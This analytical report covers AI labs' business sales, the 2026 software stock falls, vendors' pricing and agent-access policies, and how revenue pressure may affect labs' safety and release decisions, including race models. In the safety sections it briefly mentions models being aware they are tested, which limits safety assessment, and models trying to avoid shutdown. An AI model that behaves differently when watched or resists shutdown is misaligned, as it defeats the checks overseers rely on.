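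AI agents can reduce the revenue of a vendor that charges for each person who logs in. Suppose an insurer pays $100 a month for each of 400 Salesforce seats, or $480,000 a year. An agent takes over most of the routine work, and only 100 employees still need to open Salesforce. The insurer cancels the other 300 seats, and Salesforce loses $360,000 a year, even though it still stores the same records and may process more requests than before.

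Salesforce could recover the lost $360,000 by charging for each action the agent takes. Huxiu's *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026), a reposted column and so a fairly weak source, puts Salesforce's price at about 10 cents per action. At that price, the agent would need to take 3.6 million paid actions a year, or six per claim, since the insurer handles 50,000 claims a month. Six is plausible, which helps explain why access by agents has become such a contested part of software contracts.

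The labs are also building replacements for some of the established companies' software. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that in November 2026 Anthropic launched applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's.

### The falls in software shares

Software shares fell in early 2026 after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. By 18 January, shares in companies that sell software by subscription were down 15% for the year, according to Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026).

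On 30 January Anthropic added plugins that adapted Cowork to fields such as law, sales and finance. Software stocks fell most the following Tuesday, 3 February. In this table, the figures for Intuit, Adobe and Microsoft are from Asianet Newsable's *From ADBE To MSFT To CRM, Legacy Software Stocks Get Smoked*, and the rest are from Gold and Towfighi (2026), *Anthropic’s new AI tool sends shudders through software stocks*.

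| Shares | Main business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | legal and financial information | 15.8%, its largest ever |
| RELX | legal and scientific information | 14% |
| Intuit | accounting and tax software | 11% |
| Adobe | design software | 7.3% |
| Microsoft | office software and cloud computing | 3% |
| A fund tracking the US software industry | | 5.7% |

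The three companies that sell legal services or legal information fell furthest, which is consistent with investors reacting to the plugins. But the plugins can explain only part of the longer decline. The Business Times' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* reported that the S&P 500 software index had lost nearly 13% in five sessions and stood 26% below its October peak, so it was already about 15% below the peak before those sessions began.

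By late February, fear of AI had wiped $1.6 trillion off software companies' market value that year, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate cited in TechTarget's *Potential Salesforce pricing reset latest sign of 'SaaSpocalypse'*. RecentlyHeard's *Salesforce Launches Headless 360 To Turn Its Entire Platform Into Infrastructure* reported that one large software fund was still about 28% below its September peak in mid-April.

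Many analysts thought the market had overreacted. Mark Murphy of JPMorgan told The Business Times that it was an "illogical leap" to conclude from a set of productivity plugins that every company would write its own replacements for critical software. Nick Dempsey of Barclays doubted that general models could replace specialist expertise.

Software shares had partly recovered by November. Microsoft was up about 10% for the year in late October. Salesforce was down 27% for the year on 2 December, according to AskTraders' *Salesforce Beats Q3 Estimates but Stock Plunges After Hours*, but up 31% from its twelve-month low.

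### What the vendors' results showed

Salesforce's results, published that evening, support both sides. Quarterly revenue was $11.63 billion, above analysts' forecasts. Of that, $470 million came from Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought since the same quarter a year earlier. Without Informatica, revenue grew about 9%.

Salesforce's shares fell about 11% in after-hours trading after it forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the next quarter, below the $12.34 billion analysts had expected, according to Reuters' *Salesforce trotz Rekordquartal mit enttäuschendem Ausblick*. The company also expects growth in revenue already under contract for the next twelve months to slow from 15% to about 10%. About four percentage points of the earlier growth came from Informatica, so the slowdown is milder than it appears.

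Salesforce's earnings per share grew 27%, but this overstates how well the business is doing, because the company bought back $25 billion of its own shares, which left 14% fewer shares to divide the profit among. Its long-term debt rose from $10.4 billion to $39.3 billion between January and October.

Microsoft's revenue from business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 grew 18% in the quarter to September. SAP's cloud revenue grew 22% in the second quarter of 2026, and its total revenue grew 9%. Neither company's figures show the collapse that investors feared in February.

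However, the results would look much the same if customers were planning to cut seats at their next renewal. The insurer can tell its staff to use an agent today and still owe Salesforce for 400 seats until its contract ends. Salesforce's total contracted revenue fell from $66.3 billion in July to $65.3 billion in October, which is a small warning sign, although the timing of a few large renewals could explain it.

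### Bundling AI into existing products

The simplest response is to include AI in software the customer already buys. Google did this in January 2025, when it added its Gemini assistant to Workspace business subscriptions. The standard plan went from $12 to $14 per user a month, and customers no longer had to pay $20 extra for the AI.

A lab would find it hard to match the price of a bundle like this. If the insurer used Google Workspace, the price increase would cost it $72,000 a year for 3,000 employees, while its company-wide contract with the lab costs $900,000 for the same number of seats. The lab therefore has to persuade the insurer that its product is much better, or sell it agents that do work the bundled assistant can't.

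Microsoft made the largest update yet to its Copilot assistant in October 2026, combining chat, coding and agents in one product. Daily users rose nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. The number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats grew eightfold. Without totals, it is hard to tell from these growth rates how Copilot compares with ChatGPT or Claude.

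Salesforce puts more AI into its expensive editions and hopes customers will upgrade. Salesforce says these editions' share of its sales and customer service licences grew by nearly 30% in the quarter to October, but was still only about 6%.

### Offering a choice of models

Vendors also try to avoid depending on any one lab. In October 2026 SAP announced that customers could build agents in its Joule Studio with their choice of more than 70 models, while SAP supplies the business information.

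SAP adopted this strategy after discovering that its platform added nothing to the agents customers built on it. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, said a customer could get the same results by building an agent with Anthropic's model alone, Computer Weekly's *Sapphire 2026* reports. SAP's tools for building agents weren't properly connected to its business data. Klein called this a "Code Red moment" and had SAP's engineers rebuild the platform. He said early customers made him confident in the new version, which is encouraging, but he has an interest in promoting it.

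Some customers want a choice of AI models for reasons other than price. SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, said clients regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere unsuitable, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026). Export controls and European worries about relying on foreign technology also affect what they ask for.

Microsoft has the best evidence that customers use several models when given the choice. The number of customers building with several models on Foundry, its platform for AI developers, grew fivefold in a year.

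The vendors still need the labs. In August 2026 Salesforce made Claude the default model for reasoning in its Agentforce agents and its messaging app Slack, as part of a partnership called Claudeforce. A little over three months later it announced ChatGPTforce with OpenAI. Salesforce gains bargaining power by working with both labs, but it remains a customer of at least one of them.

Several vendors also own shares in the labs. Microsoft has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Salesforce's venture capital arm invested in Anthropic in 2023. If the labs' agents take business from these vendors, gains on those shares could offset part of the loss.

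### Restricting or charging for access to data

SAP has gone furthest in restricting outside agents. In April 2026 it published a policy that bans AI systems from planning and making their own calls to its APIs, through which other software reaches SAP's data. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents. Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* explains that an outside agent has to go through SAP's assistant, Joule, to make full use of SAP's information about the business. Huxiu reports that SAP began blocking forbidden calls on 9 June.

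Under this arrangement, Claude interprets the insurer's request and sends its own request to Joule, which uses another model to interpret it. The insurer pays for both Claude and Joule. SAP also offers a gateway that accepts requests through MCP, but it leaves out Joule's business context, and SAP charges a fee for each call, which critics describe as an "agent tax".

SAP says the policy protects a system that many customers share. Agents can send far more requests than people do, and a badly designed one could slow the system down or copy large amounts of data. Techzine argues that SAP could have limited the rate of requests instead, and that if Joule were better, customers would choose it without being forced to.

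The evidence on Joule's popularity is limited. A survey by DSAG, the association of German-speaking SAP customers, found that only 3% used Joule in production, while 77% of those using AI used Microsoft Copilot. SAP objects that fewer than 100 organisations took part. In a sample of that size, 3% is at most three organisations, so the survey suggests low use but can't measure it precisely.

It is also unclear whether the policy binds existing customers. That depends on whether each contract lets SAP add conditions through documents it publishes later, according to National Law Review's *SAP’s New API Policy Raises New Compliance and Continuity Risks* (2026). Dr. Web's *SAP API Policy* reports that DSAG has made a similar objection and asked for more time to adapt.

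By October, SAP was presenting itself as more open. It announced a gateway that lets outside agents call on Joule's agents, and its technology chief, Philipp Herzig, promised "full interoperability" in ITWeb's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*. But these outside agents still work through SAP's agents. SAP's strong second-quarter cloud sales don't show that customers accept the policy, because it was only weeks old and few could have left that quickly.

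Salesforce and ServiceNow chose to let outside agents use their platforms. In April 2026 Salesforce launched Headless 360, which lets agents such as Claude Code use its data and functions directly. ServiceNow followed in May with Action Fabric, which opens its customers' workflows and approval chains to any agent.

This approach has an advantage for work that must follow fixed rules. To pay a claim, the insurer's agent can start a workflow that always checks the policy, the amount and the second approval in the same order. The model decides when to start the workflow, but it can't skip a step.

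Salesforce gave agents access before it set prices for that access. On 2 December it said that eligible subscriptions would include some access for agents acting for one employee, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, a machine-written summary. Agents that work across a whole organisation will use Flex Credits, which customers buy from Salesforce. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) also reports that these more autonomous agents will use credits.

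Use of Salesforce by outside agents was growing fast before the new prices, with weekly calls to its MCP servers rising more than sixfold in the quarter to October. The next few quarters will show how much of that use customers are willing to pay for.

### Charging for usage or results

Microsoft still charges for each Copilot user, but it is adding usage charges, which customers pay in credits for some of the work that agents do. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026. Microsoft can therefore earn more from a customer even if the customer stops adding users.

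Salesforce is offering to charge for results. In August 2026 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told investors that customers could choose an Agentforce contract tied to the extra revenue or cost savings the agents produce. His example was a $2 charge for helping a customer earn $20 or $40, according to Exame's *Salesforce está migrando para o modelo "pague se a IA concluir a tarefa"* (2026).

Outcome pricing requires the two sides to agree on what the agent achieved. Suppose the insurer's sales rise 5% in a year when it has also cut prices and hired more staff. The insurer pays Salesforce more if the agent gets the credit, so they have opposing incentives when judging its contribution. Narrow results, such as whether a chatbot answered a customer's question without a human, are easier to check. Fin, a customer service company that Salesforce agreed to buy for $3.6 billion, charges on roughly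 that basis.

Salesforce's AI bookings rose 180% in the year to October, and customers' use of Flex Credits rose nearly 150% in one quarter. MarketBeat gives no dollar amounts for either, and neither figure separates outcome contracts from other AI sales. Salesforce has therefore not yet shown that charging for results can replace the income from seats.

Usage charges also make bills harder to predict. Huxiu reports that 78% of IT managers had received an unexpected bill and that 61% had cut projects as a result, though it doesn't make clear who ran the survey. TechTarget's article argues that confusing prices are a greater threat to software vendors than customers building their own software. The labs have the same problem, and OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only once a task is complete.

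### Who is winning business customers?

Much of the public evidence on market share comes from Ramp, the payments company whose data showed first-time buyers choosing Anthropic about three times as often as OpenAI in early 2026. Ramp counts a business as a lab's customer if it pays that lab any amount through Ramp. The sample covers more than 70,000 American businesses and leans towards technology companies, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

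Anthropic led OpenAI three to one among new buyers, but it did not have three times as many customers overall because OpenAI had signed up many businesses earlier. Anthropic took the lead in business adoption in April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Kharazian (2026), the economist who runs Ramp's index.

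| Share of businesses on Ramp paying each lab, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | almost 44% | almost 40% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Both labs' shares jumped by nearly seven percentage points between April and May, probably because Ramp changed its sample or method. Comparing the labs within each month is therefore safer than using the table to measure growth. These monthly comparisons show Anthropic with a small, steady lead since the spring.

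OpenAI objected that large customers don't pay for multimillion-dollar contracts with a company card. This objection only partly applies to Ramp, which also handles invoices. But Ramp does miss large companies that manage their spending through other providers, and it would probably record a purchase of Claude through AWS as a payment to Amazon.

October's figures suggest that these gaps matter. Businesses on Ramp increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens by only 0.5% that month, while Anthropic's run rate rose 14%. Either most of the growth came from customers outside Ramp's data, or the run rate overstated it. For OpenAI, Ramp's data showed growth of 2.1%, close to the flat sales the company reported internally.

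Even within Ramp's sample, the number of customers a lab has is a poor guide to its revenue. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two labs' revenue from the sample. The median business in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee a month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business in the whole sample. Losing one of the largest customers could therefore reduce a lab's revenue more than losing a thousand typical ones.

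*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, states, based on Ramp's data, that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. That is true of businesses on Ramp, but the figure for all American businesses could well be lower, because Ramp's customers lean towards technology.

The labs' revenue is better evidence of which lab is ahead than Ramp's count. Business customers paid Anthropic more than twice as much as they paid OpenAI in the third quarter. That gap is much larger than the one in Ramp's count, even after allowing for differences in how the labs account for sales through cloud providers.

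Neither comparison includes Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, which many companies buy as part of a larger subscription. If the insurer's staff use Gemini inside Google Workspace, there may be no separate AI payment to count. The established vendors' share of AI use is therefore probably larger than their share of visible AI spending.

### Cheaper models and price cuts

The average price that businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens fell 21% in October, so the labs earned less per token. Since the businesses still spent slightly more in total, they must have used about 28% more tokens.

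The Decoder reported in the spring that OpenAI had raised prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5, and that image processing cost three times as much with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as with the previous version. Uber's technology chief said the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. OpenAI later cut the price of its cheaper model Luna by 80%.

Open-weight models add to the pressure. Their developers publish the trained models, so any company with suitable hardware can run them, and cloud providers compete to offer them cheaply. Microsoft's revenue from open-source models on Foundry rose tenfold in a year, although Microsoft did not disclose the starting amount.

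A lower price doesn't always justify switching models. The insurer's claims system costs $1,950 a month in tokens. If an open-weight model cost a tenth as much, the insurer would save about $21,000 a year. Testing the new model and getting it approved might cost $50,000 in staff time, and the insurer would need more than two years to recover that. The coding agent costs $20,000 a month, so the possible saving is about ten times larger, but programmers would notice if the cheaper model made more mistakes.

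Spending on Ramp fits this pattern. The labs' most capable models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before, so open-weight models accounted for at most about 30%. Their actual use may be higher, because a company that runs one on rented hardware pays a cloud bill rather than a model fee.

Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheaper, faster models, since answering a question about a delivery rarely requires the best model. If he is right, the labs' next large market will be less profitable per token than coding.

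SpaceXAI, the lab that makes Grok, is also competing for business customers. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. Kharazian thinks it could spread from programmers to other staff, as Anthropic did, and that it will push down both labs' prices.

### Will models become interchangeable?

If several models can do a job equally well, the company that holds the customer's data can choose the cheapest. Salesforce could charge the insurer 10 cents for an action and send the work to whichever lab charges the least. The labs would have to keep cutting prices, and Salesforce would keep more of the 10 cents.

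Customers seem willing to use more than one lab. In October, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for some form of AI, while the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that paid for any AI. If one lab raises its prices or falls behind, these businesses already have an account with the other.

OpenAI's surge after GPT-6 and its stall after GPT-6.2 suggest that customers switch because they think one model is better than another. A weak release would have mattered less if the models had been interchangeable. A lab can charge a high price while it is ahead. The two labs' combined revenue rose by $8.7 billion in a single quarter, while Salesforce's quarterly revenue rose by $1.4 billion in a year.

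Herzig of SAP told ITWeb that companies can switch models when their use of AI is fairly generic, but that tailoring a system to one model brings some lock-in. A claims system that a lab's engineers have spent six months adjusting is therefore much harder to move to another model than a tool that summarises documents.

The vendors' case depends on their business context being worth paying for. Klein admitted that Anthropic's model did as well without SAP's old platform, which is evidence against this. SAP can reply that it had connected the data badly and needs to connect it properly. The insurer might also be able to give Claude the same context itself by connecting it to several systems at once. SAP's restrictions make that harder, which is presumably part of their purpose.

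Cheaper and better models could also make the software easier to replace. Salesforce is testing Maestro, a product that helps companies migrate from other vendors' software, starting with ServiceNow's. More than 1,000 customers had joined the trial by December. If AI makes it cheap to move records from ServiceNow to Salesforce, it could also make it cheap to move them from Salesforce to a new competitor. Customers might then keep most of the savings from cheaper models, because neither the labs nor the vendors could capture those savings by raising prices.

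Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, expects the labs to take personal productivity software first, because one person can decide to switch. He thinks systems of record are safer for now but will lose workflows one at a time. At the insurer, claims handlers might work entirely in Claude while Salesforce keeps the records and charges for six actions per claim. The more it would cost the insurer to move its records elsewhere, the more Salesforce could raise that charge.

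## How could sales growth influence safety and release decisions?

Growing sales give a frontier lab reasons to release models sooner, but also reasons to be careful. A lab loses money when its new model is late, and it can lose more when a model embarrasses a large customer. The incentive to be careful works fairly well for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves, but poorly for harms to everyone else, such as a cyberattack on a stranger or a loss of control over AI.

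Revenue shapes safety and release decisions only if those decisions affect the lab's income and the people making them act differently as a result. Sales data can help show the effect on income, but showing that people acted differently requires evidence of what labs did when safety and income conflicted.

### Pressure towards faster or looser releases

The most direct pressure comes from customers who can switch. If a rival's coding agent is better, the insurer's programmers can start using it the same day. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

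Some of the best data on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that 70% of its users had used at least two providers. Of the ten models with the highest spending, 70% were still in the top ten after four weeks, 50% after eight and 35% after twelve. For model developers, the figures were 92%, 87% and 80%. Much of the money therefore moves between models without leaving the leading developers.

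That doesn't show that a lab could stop releasing models and keep its place, because the leading developers were still releasing new models when they kept theirs. OpenRouter also makes switching models unusually easy and attracts many programmers. An insurer with a tested claims system would switch more slowly than OpenRouter's users.

Fixed costs add to the pressure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under financing agreements. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, from the newsletter itbb, points out that a pause could also put Anthropic in conflict with its cloud providers, which are among its largest investors. Anthropic has enough cash that default is unlikely any time soon, but its managers still have to explain a bad quarter.

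Staff and founders also own shares. If an employee holds $5 million of stock and delaying a model would cut the share price by 10%, the delay would cost her $500,000. She would have a reason to oppose it even if she had promised the shares to charity, since a lower price would mean a smaller donation. But a disaster would lower the price too, so her shares give her a reason to hurry only if she thinks the delay threatens their value more than the risk of a disaster does.

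Finally, safeguards can put customers off. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Anthropic said it would keep data from all use of its Fable model for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no retention. An insurer that handles medical reports might refuse those terms. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists the policy among the likely reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, though nobody has separated its effect from that of disappointing models. Checks on who is using a model also reduce sales. For example, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's sales came from customers it wants to block.

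Investors won't always push for faster progress. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester expected a listed Anthropic to favour lower running costs over new capabilities in Claude Code. Shareholders who want profit could object to the cost of the next training run as well as to a delay in selling the resulting model.

### Pressure towards safety

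Companies will pay for a model they can rely on. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, concluded that businesses with critical tasks accept high prices for quality and stability. Some safety problems also make a model unreliable. An insurer, for example, doesn't want an agent that invents policy terms, leaks medical records or deletes a database.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models who pays to prevent such accidents. One AI provider sells a model to several competing companies. The model cuts their costs but occasionally causes an accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each company. Each company decides how much further safety training to pay for, and then how much to produce. More safety training makes accidents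 rarer, with diminishing returns.

In this model, competing companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's combined profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The AI lab may spend too little because it shares the benefit with its customers. Suppose a safer AI model would save the insurer $1 million a year, but the lab could raise its price by only $400,000. The lab would not spend $600,000 a year on the improvement, even though the two companies together would gain $400,000 a year. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that customers bear the cost of accidents, so the results apply best to everyday failures.

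A lab could lose several large customers at once after a public failure. Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 had no long-term contracts, according to the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Regulators can also interrupt sales. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear of losing billions in the same way.

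However, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring stricter regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless lab would therefore bear only some of the commercial damage it caused, and more careful rivals could suffer for its mistake.

Liability should grow with use, because more customers and more independent agents create more ways to cause harm. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Without insurance, a lab has more reason to avoid large claims. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so if one worth $1.6 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear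 at most 16% of the cost.

Revenue can also pay for safety research. Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research compute to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In its prospectus, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, but gave no spending figure.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites accounts in which one frontier lab spent at least 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. If that lab is Anthropic and nearly all of that compute went to research, safety research used roughly $0.4 billion of compute in the third quarter. That would be a large sum for a research field, but only about 2.5% of revenue.

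More sales do not necessarily lead to more safety research, because labs can use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models or test existing ones. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". When demand exceeds capacity, a lab gives up potential revenue by using chips for safety research.

Sales make a lab less dependent on any one investor. Anthropic no longer needs Amazon or Google to pay for each new model, though it still needs their chips and their sales channels.

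The next table gives observations that would support or weaken each claim.

| Claim | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Labs hurry because customers switch | Labs cut testing short when a rival releases a model | Labs keep to planned testing despite losing sales |
| Fixed costs make labs hurry | Testing gets shorter when revenue misses its target | Testing time does not vary with revenue |
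| Shareholdings bias decisions | Staff with more stock at stake favour earlier releases | Large shareholders back delays that lower the price |
| Labs loosen safeguards to win sales | A lab drops a safeguard after complaints, with no new evidence about the risk | A lab keeps a safeguard that measurably costs it customers |
| Demand for reliability improves safety | Buyers pay more for models with fewer accidents, and labs respond | Buyers choose on price and capability alone |
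| Fear of public failure makes labs careful | Large customers leave after an incident, and labs add testing | Sales and testing stay the same after an incident |
| Liability makes labs careful | Labs add protections where they face more lawsuits | Protections do not vary with legal risk |
| Revenue pays for safety | Safety research grows at least as fast as sales | Its share of compute shrinks as sales grow |
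| Revenue protects independence | A lab refuses a major investor's demand once it can fund itself | Investors keep the same influence through chips and contracts |

### Which risks will customers pay to reduce?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote the main analysis of market incentives for AI safety, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when they were researchers at OpenAI and well before the labs had large business customers. It starts from the ordinary economics of product safety. Buyers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish violations. A company that expects to be in business for a long time should therefore find safety worth paying for.

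This depends on buyers knowing how safe a product is. The insurer can count a model's errors in a trial, but it can't easily find out whether the model would help an attacker take down a hospital's computers, or whether it would try to avoid being shut down. The lab may not know either. Anthropic told investors that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

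The other major gap is harm to third parties. Suppose two models handle claims equally well, but one is more likely to help a stranger build a weapon. The insurer gains almost nothing from choosing the safer one, so it has little reason to pay extra or accept more refused requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a typical market failure, because the developer doesn't bear the full cost to society.

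Askell and colleagues add that courts struggle to assign responsibility for diffuse harms, such as declining trust in online information. They also doubt lawsuits would deter a lab from building a system that put it far ahead of everyone else, because any penalty might come too late.

Itbb gives an example of safety work that customers don't seem to reward. SaferAI, an organisation that grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, yet Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion. Itbb argues that the market rewards visible acts, such as refusing a military customer, and ignores restraint in training that outsiders can't see. The example fits this argument but is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic's sales were growing so fast that a moderate loss of sales from the lower score would have been impossible to detect.

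Some protections serve both customers and the public. Strong security against theft keeps customers' data safe and keeps a dangerous model away from criminals. An agent that reliably obeys its instructions is more useful to a business and less likely to break into someone else's system. Labs will therefore probably invest more in these areas than in, for example, long tests for a danger that no customer has experienced.

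### Models of a race between labs

Even a lab that wants to be careful may cut precautions because its rivals might get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

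In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ*, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is large, the more capable team usually wins, so teams gain little from cutting precautions.

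Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the teams choose that safety level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

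With *µ* = 1, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

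In this model, outcomes are safest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

Commercial success plausibly raises *e*, because a lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute has more to lose if a rival takes its customers. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, while real labs release models every few months and can recover from second place. It also assumes that precautions only slow a lab down, although reliability can win customers. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later sometimes do better, and that labs would have less reason to race if being first brought little advantage.

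*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a newer paper, models two companies that respond to each other over time. Each continually chooses how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading company gets too far ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The companies race when that danger is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

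In this model, companies that care more about distant profits are more willing to hold back. A stock market listing could therefore encourage racing if managers worried mainly about next quarter's results, or restraint if they were protecting decades of future profits.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing about rivals' progress increases danger. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions only once. Companies that keep watching each other can respond when one speeds up, which discourages both from speeding up.

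*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a separate model to estimate how much of the labs' speed comes from competition for commercial leadership. In the model, three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all kept to the pace that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

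At the racing pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative risk, measured as a sum of monthly risks, by 8.3 percentage points. A lab that cared only about getting its profits early and its own share of the danger would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.75 points. Gan attributes the difference to competition for the prize.

That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on making models more capable, and sets the strength of competition to produce that result, so competition accounts for whatever the other two motives don't explain. The prize in the model is leadership at the end of the race, and excludes payments from customers along the way. The model is therefore more relevant to the appeal of future dominance than to pressure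 from this quarter's sales.

### What would a delayed release cost?

Askell and colleagues argue that labs are more likely to cooperate on safety if a careful lab loses little when others are careless. A lab that delays a release alone risks such a loss, and Anthropic's recent growth allows a rough estimate of its size.

Take a lab with quarterly revenue of $17 billion that is growing 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026. Without a delay, it would earn $25 billion next quarter, an increase of $8 billion. The estimate makes four assumptions:

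- The new model was due on the first day of a 90-day quarter.
- New models would bring in either one third or all of the $8 billion.
- Those extra sales would arrive evenly over the quarter.
- The lab loses them during the delay and then catches up at once.

| Length of delay | One third of growth from new models | All growth from new models |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $1.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
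| 90 days | $2.7 billion | $8.0 billion |

These lost sales equal 7% to 32% of the next quarter's expected revenue. Profit would fall by less, because the lab would also avoid the cost of serving those sales and the fees on any made through cloud providers. At Anthropic's cost and fee rates in the first half of 2026, the lab would lose about 68 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales, or $1.2 billion to $5.4 billion in total.

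Even the low figure would have used up most of Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit, which was $1.4 billion before its donation charge. But the high figure is only about 2% of the combined total of the cash and investments it held in June and the money it raised in November. Anthropic could afford the delay, but explaining it to shareholders would be harder.

The loss could be smaller for several reasons. One is that a lab growing steadily through a quarter ends it with sales well above the quarter's average. By then, this lab would be earning at a rate of about $20.5 billion a quarter, so even if growth stopped, it would lose about $1.9 billion in 60 days or $4.5 billion in 90.

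Customers may also be happy to wait for a new model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of models that anyone can download, suggests that companies may keep using a version they have tested and adjusted even after a stronger one appears. Rivals may lack the capacity to take new customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions after demand for its Kimi K3 model exceeded what it could serve. A lab that is itself short of compute may already be turning customers away, so it would lose fewer sales if its models became less attractive.

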